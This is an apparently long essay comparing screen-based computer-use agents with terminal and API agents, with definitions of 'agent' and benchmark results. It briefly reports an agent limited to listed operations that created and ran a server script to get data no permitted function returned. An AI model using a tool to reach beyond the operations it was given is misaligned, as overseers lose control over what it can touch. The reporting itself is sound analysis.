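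In a follow-up experiment, the researchers replaced the terminal and file system with a single function, `api_call`, which took a method, a path, a body and a query and could send any request to the platform. This function closed nearly all of the gap between the fixed lists and the terminal. For the model, calling `api_call` is an ordinary tool call, with the same form as a call to `get_weather`. The relevant distinction is therefore whether a function's author decided what it would do or left that to the caller, rather than whether the interface is a function.

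An agent with a fixed list of functions can sometimes perform many operations that aren't on the list. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent limited to the 83 operations listed by the connector's developers needed data that none of them returned. One of those operations could create scripts on the server, so the agent wrote and ran a script that fetched the data.

The experiment is a limited test of the screen. The researchers work for ServiceNow, and they chose platforms with extensive APIs because they wanted to know whether anything more is needed when an API exists. The tasks were simple, and most took only a handful of API calls. The browser agent wasn't a computer-use agent in the narrow sense, because it could read the page's structure as text and run JavaScript. These limits don't change the finding that the fixed lists performed poorly, but the near-tie between terminal and browser may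 not extend to software without a good API.

### What code cannot reach

One argument for general computer use is that code can't reach some software and some state. Bechard and colleagues looked for such cases and found one they call a genuine gap. ServiceNow has a drag-and-drop editor for automated workflows, such as one that emails a colleague every day about urgent incidents. The platform's public APIs don't expose the editor, so a terminal agent has no reliable way to build the workflow, while a browser agent can build it by clicking. They consider such cases uncommon and their benchmark contains none, so they give an example of the gap but don't measure it.

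Other tasks were possible with code but awkward. The terminal agent failed every impersonation task, which a browser agent completes in two clicks. A program could have captured and replayed the session's cookies, but no agent discovered this. Forty tasks required values shown in dashboard charts. The terminal agent had to recompute these from the underlying tables, and sometimes got a slightly different number because the chart rounds or formats its values. The browser agent could read the chart directly but scored no better on these tasks.

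"Code" can include operating a graphical interface, since a program can move a mouse, as in OpenAI's recommended set-up for GPT-6 Astra. A shell agent with a display and a model that reads images can therefore do whatever a computer-use agent can. The reverse is often true, because a computer-use agent on an ordinary desktop can open a terminal and type commands. A locked-down browser has no terminal and many servers have no display, but these are limits on the agent's access rather than its abilities.

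The defender can still make a smaller claim that is worth making. For some software, the only complete view of the current state is an image intended for a person, and an agent that can't interpret the image can't do the work, however well it programs. An old booking system that staff see through a remote desktop window would be an example. How much software is like this is an empirical question, and the answer changes as vendors make more functions available through APIs.

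### How much software the connectors cover

The counterargument is that the share of software agents can operate only through its interface is shrinking. MCP gives any developer a standard way to publish functions for agents. WebMCP, a related proposal for websites, lets a page declare functions, such as booking a flight, to an agent in the browser. Google's *WebMCP is available for early preview* (2026) announced its release for testing. Google says in its current documentation that calling a declared function is more reliable than operating the page, which may take many steps, each open to misinterpretation. If most software published adequate functions, the coverage argument would become obsolete.

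MCP has grown. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) found 124,267 distinct connectors in listings from 17 marketplaces. They extracted 1.33 million functions from the connectors' source code and sorted most of them into 58,915 capabilities. About 85% of the sorted functions served fields other than software development, including finance, media and healthcare. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) had earlier counted about 177,000 public functions, using downloads as a rough measure of use. The two totals don't give a growth rate, because Tang and colleagues searched many more connectors.

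These counts are independent, but they don't measure how much of common software an agent can operate, because they leave out operations that have no function. The totals also include many duplicates, such as 18 functions from different connectors that all send an email through Gmail, though almost a quarter of the capabilities have only one function. Tang and colleagues read the source code without running it, so some functions in their collection may no longer work.

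Bechard and colleagues come closer to measuring coverage, though only for three platforms. They took widely used, unmodified open-source connectors and checked which benchmark tasks their functions could express. The success rates in this table are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the tasks that passed this check.

| Platform | Functions in the connector | Tasks the connector can express | Success with the fixed list | Success with a terminal |
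|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 120 of 330 (36%) | 24.2% | 75.8% |
| GitLab | 81 | 127 of 192 (66%) | 66.9% | 80.2% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 197 of 207 (95%) | 58.4% | 66.0% |

ERPNext's connector had the fewest functions but covered the most tasks. Its seven functions work on any type of record, while ServiceNow's 83 are narrow. The ServiceNow connector had no function for ordering from the service catalogue, reading a dashboard chart or handling hardware records, among other things. The success rates also show that having a function for an operation often isn't enough. A function that creates an incident might accept only a handful of fields where the underlying API accepts dozens, and an agent that needs one of the missing fields can't complete the task. These were community-built connectors in their default configurations, so better ones could narrow the gap.

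Official connectors can also be incomplete. Chakra's *Don't Bet on One Sensor*, from early 2026, calls Notion's connector arguably the most complete on the market, but reports that it had no function for configuring database views or changing access permissions. Figma's was mostly for reading designs, and Canva's covered a fraction of the product. Chakra sells training environments that combine screens with functions, so it has a commercial reason to say that agents need both. Vendors may also have filled these gaps since.

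Very few websites appear to use WebMCP so far. *WebMCP*, a page by the website-auditing company Lumar, reported in July 2026 that browsers were trialling the standard but almost no publisher had adopted it. It cites a survey from the same month that found deployment close to zero outside demonstrations. An article on freeCodeCamp reports a scan of 111,076 of the 200,000 most popular websites that found no use of WebMCP. The scan could have missed some sites, because it looked for an HTTP header, while WebMCP functions register in JavaScript once a page is running. Chakra also notes that websites don't have to take part.

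Connectors may well cover far more software in a few years. Bechard and colleagues urge vendors to let APIs do everything a user can do through the interface, and coding agents make connectors easier to write. But choosing the right function gets harder as the number of functions grows. Tang and colleagues gave four models crowded sets of candidate functions, either as a flat list or organised by what the functions do. Organising them raised task completion for every model, by up to 12 points. An agent is already working out unfamiliar software, even without a screen, when it has to search thousands of functions written by strangers, guess which of 18 will send the email and find out what its arguments mean.

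## What "agentic" means if the interface does not decide it

A third position is that whether a system is agentic depends on how it pursues a goal and who chooses its steps, not on whether it works through a screen, a shell or a short list of functions. Most common definitions of "agent" and "agentic" support this position, because they don't mention an interface.

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, describes how he collected 211 definitions of "agent" on Twitter and had a language model sort them into 13 groups. The confusion dates back to at least 1994. Willison quotes a paper from that year by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, which repeats a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" is as embarrassing for people who study agents as "what is intelligence?" is for mainstream AI.

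### A loop, and who controls it

After years of avoiding the word "agent", Willison settled on a definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He explains that the model requests the actions, as in the agent loop described earlier, and the goal gives the loop a stopping condition. He considered adding that a user sets the goal, but decided against it because in some products one model sets goals for another. He also did not require memory, since the conversation already contains the earlier tool calls and their results.

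Both calendar agents from the opening example meet this definition, but OpenAI's product names suggest a different one. In 2025 the company released the "Agents SDK", a set of programming libraries for running tools in a loop, and a few months later "ChatGPT agent", which Willison describes as a browser automation system. Someone who learned the word from ChatGPT agent could easily conclude that an agent is software that uses a browser.

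In a December 2024 guide for developers, Anthropic distinguishes workflows from agents by what controls the process. Workflows are "systems where LLMs and tools are orchestrated through predefined code paths", while in agents the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic calls both "agentic systems", so by its usage a system can be agentic without being an agent. Its later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, adds that agents adapt to feedback from their environment and to intermediate results.

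Control matters because a program with fixed steps can also run in a loop. For example, a program might go through an inbox, have a model label each message, and file the message under that label. It repeatedly calls a model and a tool in pursuit of a goal, but it is a workflow because the programmer decided that labelling comes first and filing second. Willison's sentence could be read as including this program, but his explanation excludes it because he describes the model as requesting the actions.

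*Workflow vs. Agent*, an explainer on Hugging Face, compares a workflow to a script and an agent to a policy, and notes that many systems combine them. For example, a programmer might define five fixed stages for processing an insurance claim and let a model run a loop inside the third.

### Definitions that come in degrees

Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper from OpenAI, see no clear line between agents and other AI systems. They use "agenticness" for how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals" in complex surroundings while people give it only limited supervision. It has four components:

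- **Goal complexity:** how hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve.
- **Environmental complexity:** how complex the surroundings are in which it can succeed, for example whether they involve several fields, several parties, long periods or many tools.
- **Adaptability:** how well it reacts to new or unexpected circumstances.
- **Independent execution:** how far it can reliably achieve its goals with little human intervention.

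A program that plays every board game expertly handles more environmental complexity than one that plays only chess, and a human customer-service representative is more adaptable than a rule-based system.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) list a different set of four properties in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. A system can have each one to a greater or lesser degree. Underspecification means being able to accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it. Directness of impact means affecting the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness means acting as if designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning means being designed or trained to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon. In their example of a literature review, a person using a search engine types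 the queries, picks the papers and writes the document, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic.

The two lists differ in how much skill they require. Shavit and colleagues' components all concern what a system can achieve. Chan and colleagues' list includes directness of impact, which suits a paper about harm because it requires no skill. Even an incompetent system can have a very direct impact if it has a company's bank login. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) also uses Chan and colleagues' list to discuss harm, noting that chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their output, while agentic systems can cause it directly.

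Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven earlier definitions and drew out four properties, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. The others are goal complexity and generality, the breadth of roles and tasks in which the system works well. Shavit and colleagues treat generality as a separate matter from agenticness, although their goal complexity already includes the range of goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add the levels up. They give each system a profile, and work through four examples:

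| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a Go-playing program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These profiles do not rank the systems by how agentic they are. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than AlphaGo on every row except autonomy, and adding up the rows would put it ahead by 10 to 7. Yet AlphaGo chooses each move in response to its opponent's last one, while ChatGPT-3.5 only answers messages.

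The efficacy scale also fits software awkwardly. It depends on how much the system can change and on whether its environment is simulated, "mediated" (the system affects the outside world only through people) or physical. An agent that pays an invoice through a bank's website isn't in a simulation, has no human intermediary and touches no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude mainly in the mediated category but add that it can affect the world more directly through computer operations, which is how computer-use agents normally act.

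### Changing the state of other systems

Another definition requires an agentic system to change other systems. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes tests by a global bank's innovation laboratory. The bank counts a system as agentic if it achieves goals on behalf of a person or another system by working out and carrying out its own series of actions that "invoke other systems and change their state". Ali and colleagues explain that these effects on other systems distinguish agentic AI from conversational assistants and make it riskier, since errors can spread into records and later decisions.

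This gives odd results as a general definition, though it is a sensible thing for a bank to care about. Suppose a model spends two hours searching a company's files and writes a report, choosing every step itself. It changed nothing in the systems it searched, so by this definition it isn't agentic. If an administrator then lets it save the report in the company's archive, it becomes agentic without getting better at anything, so the condition is at least partly about access.

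### A causal test

None of these definitions offers an experiment to distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that merely ends up achieving it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes one. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is also "optimal" at reducing the flow, but it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider.

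Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, and on the icy floor it ends up where it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.70$, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. The advantage of choosing right works out as

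$$(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

which here is 0.4. If someone moves the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, the advantage becomes $-0.4$, and a mouse that knows about the change should go left. If the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so slippery that $p = 0.25$, the mouse should again choose left, because it will probably slide right. An experimenter can vary $p$ and $q$ and see whether the choice follows. A mouse that always turns right does just as well in the original set-up and fails the test.

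The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, for example through repeated trials, which makes the test strict. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat behaves as before, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't.

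Language-model agents can learn about a change during a run, although their weights stay fixed and a literal reading of this test would seem to exclude them. Suppose someone swaps two buttons in the calendar, so that "Save" discards the event and "Discard" saves it. The GUI agent clicks "Save", finds no meeting in the calendar, and may go back and try the other button. Its weights are the same, but its later actions differ because the buttons' effects changed. Extending the test to cover such agents means letting them observe the altered effect before we judge whether they adapt.

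*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which builds on Kenton and colleagues' work, objects to their formal method. The method needs "mechanism" variables, such as the mouse's decision rule and the settings $p$ and $q$, but does not specify what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be written with or without these variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in only one version. The method also assumes that some variables represent an agent's utilities, and it is theoretical rather than practical. These problems are serious for discovering agents in arbitrary data, but they matter less for the calendar, where the experimenter already knows which system is under test, what its goal is and which button to rewire.

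### Six systems compared

The table below applies the definitions to the same systems to make them easier to compare. The pipeline extracts a date from an incoming request, drafts a reply and checks its tone, and then ordinary code sends it. The macro replays 14 recorded clicks and keystrokes to file an expense claim, and a model fills in only the expense category. The entries are judgements, since none of the works rates these systems. They assume a competent model, and the last column allows for learning within a run.

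| System | Willison: tools in a loop | Anthropic: workflow or agent | Shavit and colleagues; Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Ali and colleagues: forms and executes state-changing actions | Kenton and colleagues: adapts to changed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call that drafts an email | No | Neither | Low; a person has to send it | Low autonomy, narrow | No | No |
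| Fixed three-call pipeline | No | Workflow | Low adaptability, direct impact | Low autonomy, narrow | No, code fixes the sequence | No |
| Model choosing among five calendar and email functions in a loop | Yes | Agent | Moderate; adaptable in simple surroundings | Moderate autonomy, narrow | Yes | Yes, as far as five functions allow |
| Coding agent with a shell | Yes | Agent | High | Moderate to high autonomy, broad | Yes | Yes |
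| Recorded click macro, model fills one field | No | Workflow | Low adaptability, direct impact | Low autonomy, narrow | No, the recording fixes the sequence | No |
| General desktop agent | Yes | Agent | High | Moderate to high autonomy, broad | Yes | Yes |

The macro works entirely through a screen and calls a language model on every run, yet it is hardly agentic by any of these definitions. The model's answer fills the category field but doesn't affect what the macro does next. If the expense portal adds a pop-up, the remaining clicks land in the wrong places until somebody in the office notices and records the macro again. Kenton and colleagues would attribute that adaptation to the person. The macro does have direct impact, since it files real claims without asking anyone. In a related case, Chan and colleagues call factory robots autonomous but without agency because the robots' actions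 affect only the intended product.

The coding agent is the opposite case. To fix a failing test, it can run the test, read the error, change a file and run the test again. If it gets a new error, it may switch to a different file. It meets every definition of agentic in the table without using a screen. Together, the two cases show that using a screen is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be agentic.

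Four of the six systems also allow a cleaner comparison of interface and control. The pipeline and the five-function agent call functions, while the macro and the desktop agent use a screen. With either interface, moving control of the steps from the programmer to the model changes the answer in every yes-or-no column, but replacing functions with a screen changes none of these answers if control stays the same.

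Control over the steps makes a practical difference with or without a screen. When a notification covers "Save" or the calendar service rejects a request without an end time, a system whose model chooses the next step has a chance to recover, while a fixed sequence can recover only if its programmer foresaw the problem. This is a reason to prefer definitions based on control. A defender of general computer use could object that definitions that leave out the interface are bound to find it irrelevant. The argument would be circular if it relied only on those definitions, but the difference in recovery is separate evidence.

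### Where the interface comes back in

The five-function agent and the desktop agent match in the yes-or-no columns but differ in the graded columns because of what they can operate. The five functions have five descriptions and a limited set of errors. A desktop has many programs with their own conventions, updates that move the controls, and shared files that other people edit at the same time. This counts as environmental complexity in Shavit and colleagues' sense if the agent can succeed there.

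Generality also depends on the interface. An agent with only calendar and email functions can't edit a photograph or reconcile accounts, however good its model is, so it stays near the bottom of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale. With a desktop, the same model could operate across several domains. Its reach (the software and records it can affect) and its efficacy would also grow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that one underlying model's profile "may vary hugely" with its environment and tools, and they ask when a modified agent becomes a different one.

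Their profiles don't isolate this effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 without them on three of the four properties, but the models differ as well as the tools. The effect also isn't specific to screens. A shell opens up a similar range, so the coding agent and the desktop agent have similar entries in the table.

Some of the graded properties can also change without any change in skill or interface. When first released, OpenAI's Operator often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, as Willison reported in a post collected in *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a system that relies on a person for critical decisions has level 3 autonomy. OpenAI could have raised Operator's autonomy level by removing the confirmations, without making it any better at using a browser.

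### Are the degrees too loose to measure?

Two people could give the same system very different grades under a graded definition, because terms like "complex" and "limited supervision" have no units. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, plot agenticness on a four-axis radar chart, but they call the assessment qualitative. When they need a number, they use the success rate, because they find no standardised performance metric for agentic systems.

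The bank's tests provide more worrying evidence. Panels watched vendors demonstrate ten agent platforms and scored each from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, including planning, memory, tool use and support for common protocols. Scores on the nine dimensions rose and fell together. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this and normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.98. If scores varied by similar amounts on each dimension, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.84 between any two dimensions. Eight of the nine also correlated at 0.93 or higher with the total score. Ali and colleagues conclude that the panel had measured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs rather than nine". They think the most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which a good demonstration raises every score.

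Some caution is needed, since there were only ten platforms and a well-funded vendor may really be better at most things. The bank also kept no scores for individual panel members, so nobody can check how far they agreed. And the dimensions described commercial products, including how easy they were to use, so they didn't directly test the definitions above. Ease of use was the exception, with a correlation of only 0.66 to the total. Microsoft scored 5.00 on it, the lowest in the top group, despite coming joint third overall. The panel could evidently judge one property separately from the rest when that property was distinct.

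The results are evidence against scoring by impression. Scores on any set of dimensions would be less reliable if people gave them after a sales presentation. Ali and colleagues recommend asking for separate evidence on each dimension, such as logs of what the system did, and scoring the dimensions in separate sessions. Adaptability could have its own test, such as the one with the swapped calendar buttons.

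Graded definitions can also be made more precise. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) uses eight dimensions, each with ordered, non-overlapping levels, so evaluators can agree that one system ranks above another even if they can't say by how much. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest approximating goal complexity by the length of the tasks a system can reliably do, compared with the effort they take people. For causal impact, they propose "empowerment", a measure of how much a system's actions can influence what it later observes. They scale it from 0 to 1 and divide it into low, intermediate and comprehensive impact at 0.33 and 0.67. Those cut-offs look arbitrary, and empowerment would be hard to measure on a desktop with many programs. Task length is much more practical, although it covers only one of the four properties.

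So the complaint is fair about "agenticness" as a single quantity, but it has much less force against separate properties with their own tests.

### Is a loop too weak a condition?

The opposite complaint is that Willison's definition is too broad. It covers a model that can call only `get_weather` and calls it again whenever the result is empty, because that model is running a tool in a loop to achieve a goal. Older definitions are even broader. The textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, which Willison quotes in his collection, defines an agent as something that acts in an environment, and includes worms, thermostats, airplanes and countries.

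Several people have proposed stricter definitions. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) require a system to receive a goal rather than a specified task, choose and use tools by itself, keep track of its state across several steps, and deliver finished work without human intervention along the way. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set a much stricter standard in an October 2025 interview that Willison also quotes. He thinks of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern", and said the systems of the time fell short partly because they couldn't do computer use. His is one of the few definitions in which the interface matters directly, since most office jobs involve operating software.

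Each stricter definition has a drawback. Under Gupta and Kumar's last condition, an agent that asks for approval before paying an invoice isn't agentic, while an otherwise identical agent that pays without asking is. Karpathy's standard depends on how good the technology is, so the same design could fail one year and qualify the next. Willison also objects to definitions based on replacing staff because software can't be held accountable for its decisions as a person can.

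The better reply is to accept that the loop is a weak condition. It only distinguishes systems in which a model's choices affect what it has to deal with next from systems in which they don't. The weather-checking model and a coding agent that works for hours both meet it. They differ in capability, and asking whether each is "really" an agent doesn't help to measure that difference.

This suggests defining "agent" and "agentic capability" separately. A system is an agent if a model chooses its successive actions in pursuit of a goal. Its agentic capability is its ability to reach a goal by choosing each action based on the results of earlier ones. A model that clicks at random until its harness stops it could be an agent by the loose definition, but it has almost no agentic capability. The expense macro has none, even if it files every claim correctly for a year, because the person who recorded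 it made all the choices.

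## The same tasks through a screen and through an API

Even if the interface doesn't determine whether a system is an agent, it may affect how often the agent succeeds. A matched comparison tests this by keeping the task, starting state and scoring fixed and changing only the interface. A perfect one is hard to run because a new interface usually comes with a new harness, new permissions and a set of functions that may be well or poorly written.

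Aggarwal and Welleck recall that two years ago screen agents lagged far behind agents with task-specific APIs. They cite, among other works, *Beyond Browsing* (2024), in which Yueqi Song and colleagues studied web agents that call APIs. *MCPWorld* (2025) gave a single model three different sets of tools for its 201 tasks. This keeps the comparison simple, but another model might not show the same effect.

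### The two versions of *Programming with Pixels*

In another early experiment, *Programming with Pixels*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) tested whether an agent could do software engineering by operating the code editor VS Code the way a person does. Their benchmark has 15 kinds of task, from completing a short function to rebuilding a web page from a picture, and they ran agents on a sample of 300 tasks. The abstract of the paper's first version, from February 2025, reported that computer-use agents "can approach or even surpass specialized tool-based agents".

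Aggarwal and Welleck revised the paper in October 2025. The newest version, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), concludes instead that agents working purely by sight "perform significantly worse than specialized coding agents". The table gives the best average score in each version.

| What the agent could use | First version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|
| Screen, mouse and keyboard only | 10.2% | 22.9% |
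| The same, plus file editing and Bash commands | 46.8% | 50.7% |
| Text only (mini-swe-agent, a specialised coding agent) | – | 48.8% |

The description of the agents changed between the two versions, but the measurements didn't reverse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the first version, has nearly the same scores in both. The agents that approached or surpassed the specialists in 2025 could edit files and run shell commands through text, but the first version still counted them as computer-use agents. If the term covers only agents that work through the screen, the first version never had evidence for its headline claim, because its screen-only agents finished about one task in ten.

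The gap shrank as models improved, from 35.0 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 27.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, all released within seven months. Most of the remaining gap came from ordinary editing. On HumanEval, where the agent only has to complete a short function, screen-only agents scored 25%, while agents that also had file access scored 100%. Agents with both options showed some ability to choose the interface that suited the task. They never used the screen on HumanEval, but when they had to rebuild a web page from a picture, they took 87.5% of their actions on the screen, largely to compare their page with the original.

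A limit of 20 steps per task probably hurt the screen-only agents more than the others, because replacing a line of code takes one function call but several clicks and keystrokes.

*Programming with Pixels* also shows that agents don't always manage what their interface makes possible. In one experiment, the researchers gave agents that already had file and shell access extra functions for things they could already do with the editor's own controls, such as opening a live preview of a web page. The functions made no new outcomes possible, yet the score for rebuilding web pages rose from 48.1% to 79.5%, and the score for reproducing charts rose from 25.3% to 61.6%. Similarly, Claude succeeded at 25% of refactoring tasks, such as renaming a symbol throughout a project, but at 75% when the instructions told it to use the editor's rename and move commands. The open-ended interface already included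 the right operations, but the agents mostly didn't find them.

### 440 tasks, two sets of rules

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came much closer to a matched comparison in *GUI vs. CLI*. They assembled 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, including the audio editor Audacity, the drawing tool draw.io, LibreOffice, Zoom and Chrome. They started from an existing set of desktop tasks and kept applications for which CLI-Anything, the project that converts applications into command-line versions, had produced commands. Then they rewrote each instruction to describe the outcome instead of the clicks, dropped tasks that made sense in only one interface, added others to restore the balance, and checked the resulting tasks by hand.

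Both kinds of agent received the same instruction and starting state, and the same program inspected the final state. An agent passed a task only if every check succeeded.

Screen agents saw screenshots and could click, drag, type, scroll and use keyboard shortcuts, but could not open a terminal. Command-line agents had to make every change through the CLI-Anything commands, which the paper calls skills. They had a shell, but only to find and run those commands and to inspect files. That makes them closer to API agents than to coding agents, because they used operations prepared in advance.

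The best screen agent, which used GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%, although GPT-5.5 is the stronger model.

The screen agents and command-line agents had different strengths. One Audacity task was to add four chapter labels to a recording. Every screen agent did this by creating a label track, typing the titles and saving. Every command-line agent failed because the available commands did not reliably write the labels into the project file. One draw.io task was to build a four-page diagram with named pages, labelled boxes and connecting lines. Every command-line agent succeeded because the commands create pages, boxes and lines directly. The screen agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing.

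The draw.io case shows that an application's appearance can be misleading about what a task requires. The scorer checked for named boxes and the right connections between them, which are easy to state in text, even though drawing a diagram seems like a visual job.

GPT-5.4, working through the screen, also had a more consistent pass rate across the 12 categories of work than Codex with GPT-5.5. Its rate ranged from 42.9% to 88.2%, while Codex's ranged from 9.8% on debugging graphics to 100% on game development.

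### Three models tested both ways

The two winners differ in both interface and model, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the interface. The study tested three models with both interfaces, which allows a better comparison.

| Model | Screen | Command line | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 34.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 23.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 31.6 |
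| Mean | 54.7% | 24.6% | 30.1 |

On average, the same model passed more than twice as many tasks by screen as by command line. This 30-point gap is far larger than the differences between models, which are at most 10 points by screen and less than 1 point by command line.

Averaged over the three models, scores were higher with the screen than with the command line in ten of the 12 categories, often by a lot. On spreadsheets, the average was 52.8% with the screen and 3.7% with the command line, and on web tasks it was 76.5% and 9.8%. The command line did clearly better in game development, at 96.5% to 80.7%, and slightly better in visual design, at 45.1% to 42.5%.

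The study itself contains several reasons not to conclude from this that agents are simply better with screens.

### Why the interface doesn't account for all 30 points

The harness changed along with the interface. The command-line agents ran in Codex and Claude Code, coding products with their own prompts and default behavior, while the screen agents ran in a loop that returned screenshots. In earlier experiments, changing only the harness could move a model's score by 10 points or more, so some of the 30-point difference may come from the harness rather than the screen.

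Zhou and colleagues also prohibited the command-line agents from editing files directly. One task was to switch on a blurred background in Zoom, and its instruction named the settings file and the values to change. An ordinary coding agent would edit that file, but these agents were told to declare a task infeasible if no prepared command could do it. The rules were meant to keep general programming skill out of the comparison, which is reasonable, but the 24.6% therefore isn't an estimate of what these models can do with a shell. The result also depends on how strictly each model interpreted the rules, because Zhou and colleagues enforced them through the agents' instructions.

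The main reason is that the prepared commands were poor. Zhou and colleagues listed every check the scorer could make and searched the code for a command that would reliably produce the state each check required. They found one for only 37.6% of the checks. In one FreeCAD task, the agent had to relabel four objects in a design file. The command for opening such files expected a different format and crashed, and the agent gave up after finding no other way.

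To see how much this mattered, the researchers had Codex with GPT-5.5 repair the commands, using the scorer's code as a guide, until every check was attainable. They then reran the same agent on the 440 tasks. Its pass rate rose from 48.2% (212 tasks) to 69.3% (305 tasks), surpassing the best screen agent's.

Zhou and colleagues treat 69.3% as a diagnostic upper bound, not as a score that such an agent would get in use, because the repairs used information about a user's future requests that no developer would have. The score also comes from GPT-5.5, which they didn't test at the screen, while the 59.1% comes from GPT-5.4, which they didn't test with the repaired commands, so the difference between the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of the interface. The repair does show that better functions raised the score by 21 points for one model in one harness.

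The repairs helped unevenly. In the note-taking and reference programs, Obsidian and Zotero, the agent rose from 22.4% to 81.6%. On web tasks it stayed at 35.3%, against 88.2% for the best screen agent. It got slightly worse on documents and spreadsheets, but it lost only three tasks and two tasks, which could easily be chance. The agent still failed 135 tasks even though every check was attainable. Having a command for each operation does not ensure that an agent chooses the right ones and puts them in order, as Bechard and colleagues' tests of fixed lists had also suggested.

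The missing commands do not explain all of the low scores before the repair either. With the same original commands in Codex, GPT-5.5 passed 212 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 107. On document tasks, they passed 25 and 2. The better model evidently found ways to complete tasks with the defective commands that the weaker one missed. The 37.6% is therefore not a ceiling on the pass rate. It counts each possible check once, however many tasks rely on it, and gives no credit for commands that work only in some cases.

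Identical scoring could still favour one side. In another FreeCAD task, the agent had to add a sphere and label it "Planet". A person who adds a sphere through the menus gets an object with the internal name "Sphere", and the scorer looked for that name. The command-line agent used "Planet" for the internal name as well and failed, although its file contained the sphere. It had missed a default that the graphical program would have supplied. Zhou and colleagues count this as a genuine weakness of working by command. It would be one in a file that other programs depend on, but it would hardly matter to a user who only wanted a sphere labelled "Planet".

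### How the agents failed

Zhou and colleagues read 80 failed runs by the best agent on each side and assigned each run one main cause. For the command line, 93.8% of the failures came from commands that were missing or did not behave as documented. These failures include cases where the agent couldn't see how the application stored something and guessed. For example, when asked to change Audacity's default sample format, the agent changed a plausible setting, but Audacity keeps the real one elsewhere under a different name.

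When agents worked through the screen, 61.3% of failures came from mistakes in carrying out the procedure, such as doing steps in the wrong order, skipping a confirmation or stopping too early. The other 38.7% came from not finding the right menu or control. In one run, the agent made three labels in Audacity at exactly the right times and went through the dialog to export them to a text file. It then declared the task finished without checking for the file, which didn't exist.

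The researchers acknowledge that the categories overlap. An agent may miss a menu because it doesn't know the procedure, or get the procedure wrong because it never found the menu. A follow-up experiment helps separate the two. The researchers rewrote the instructions for 176 tasks to spell out the menu paths, the dialogs to confirm and the order of steps. GPT-5.4 then took 315 seconds per task instead of 397, about a fifth less time, but its pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one more task.

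So in these applications, the agent struggled with clicking the right things, keeping track of what had happened and completing a long sequence without a mistake, rather than with knowing what to do. However, these are well-known programs, and their manuals and tutorials may have been in a model's training data. Written instructions might help much more in software that has its own conventions.

### When both interfaces offer the same operations

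In Zhou and colleagues' study, the two sides could do different things. Aggarwal and Welleck removed that difference in their later paper on embodied tasks. They entered one computer-use agent in four competitions at a 2026 computer-vision conference. In VLNVerse, the agent had to find its way through a 3D scene by following a description, and in DialNav it had to do so by questioning a guide. In OpenSUN3D, it had to mark the part of a scanned room, such as a drawer handle, that a person would touch to perform an action. In MeViSv2, it had to mark moving objects in a video.

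For each competition, the researchers built a program with buttons and a display, which the agent operated with mouse and keyboard. The agent came first in OpenSUN3D, second in MeViSv2, third in DialNav and sixth in VLNVerse, without being tuned for any of them.

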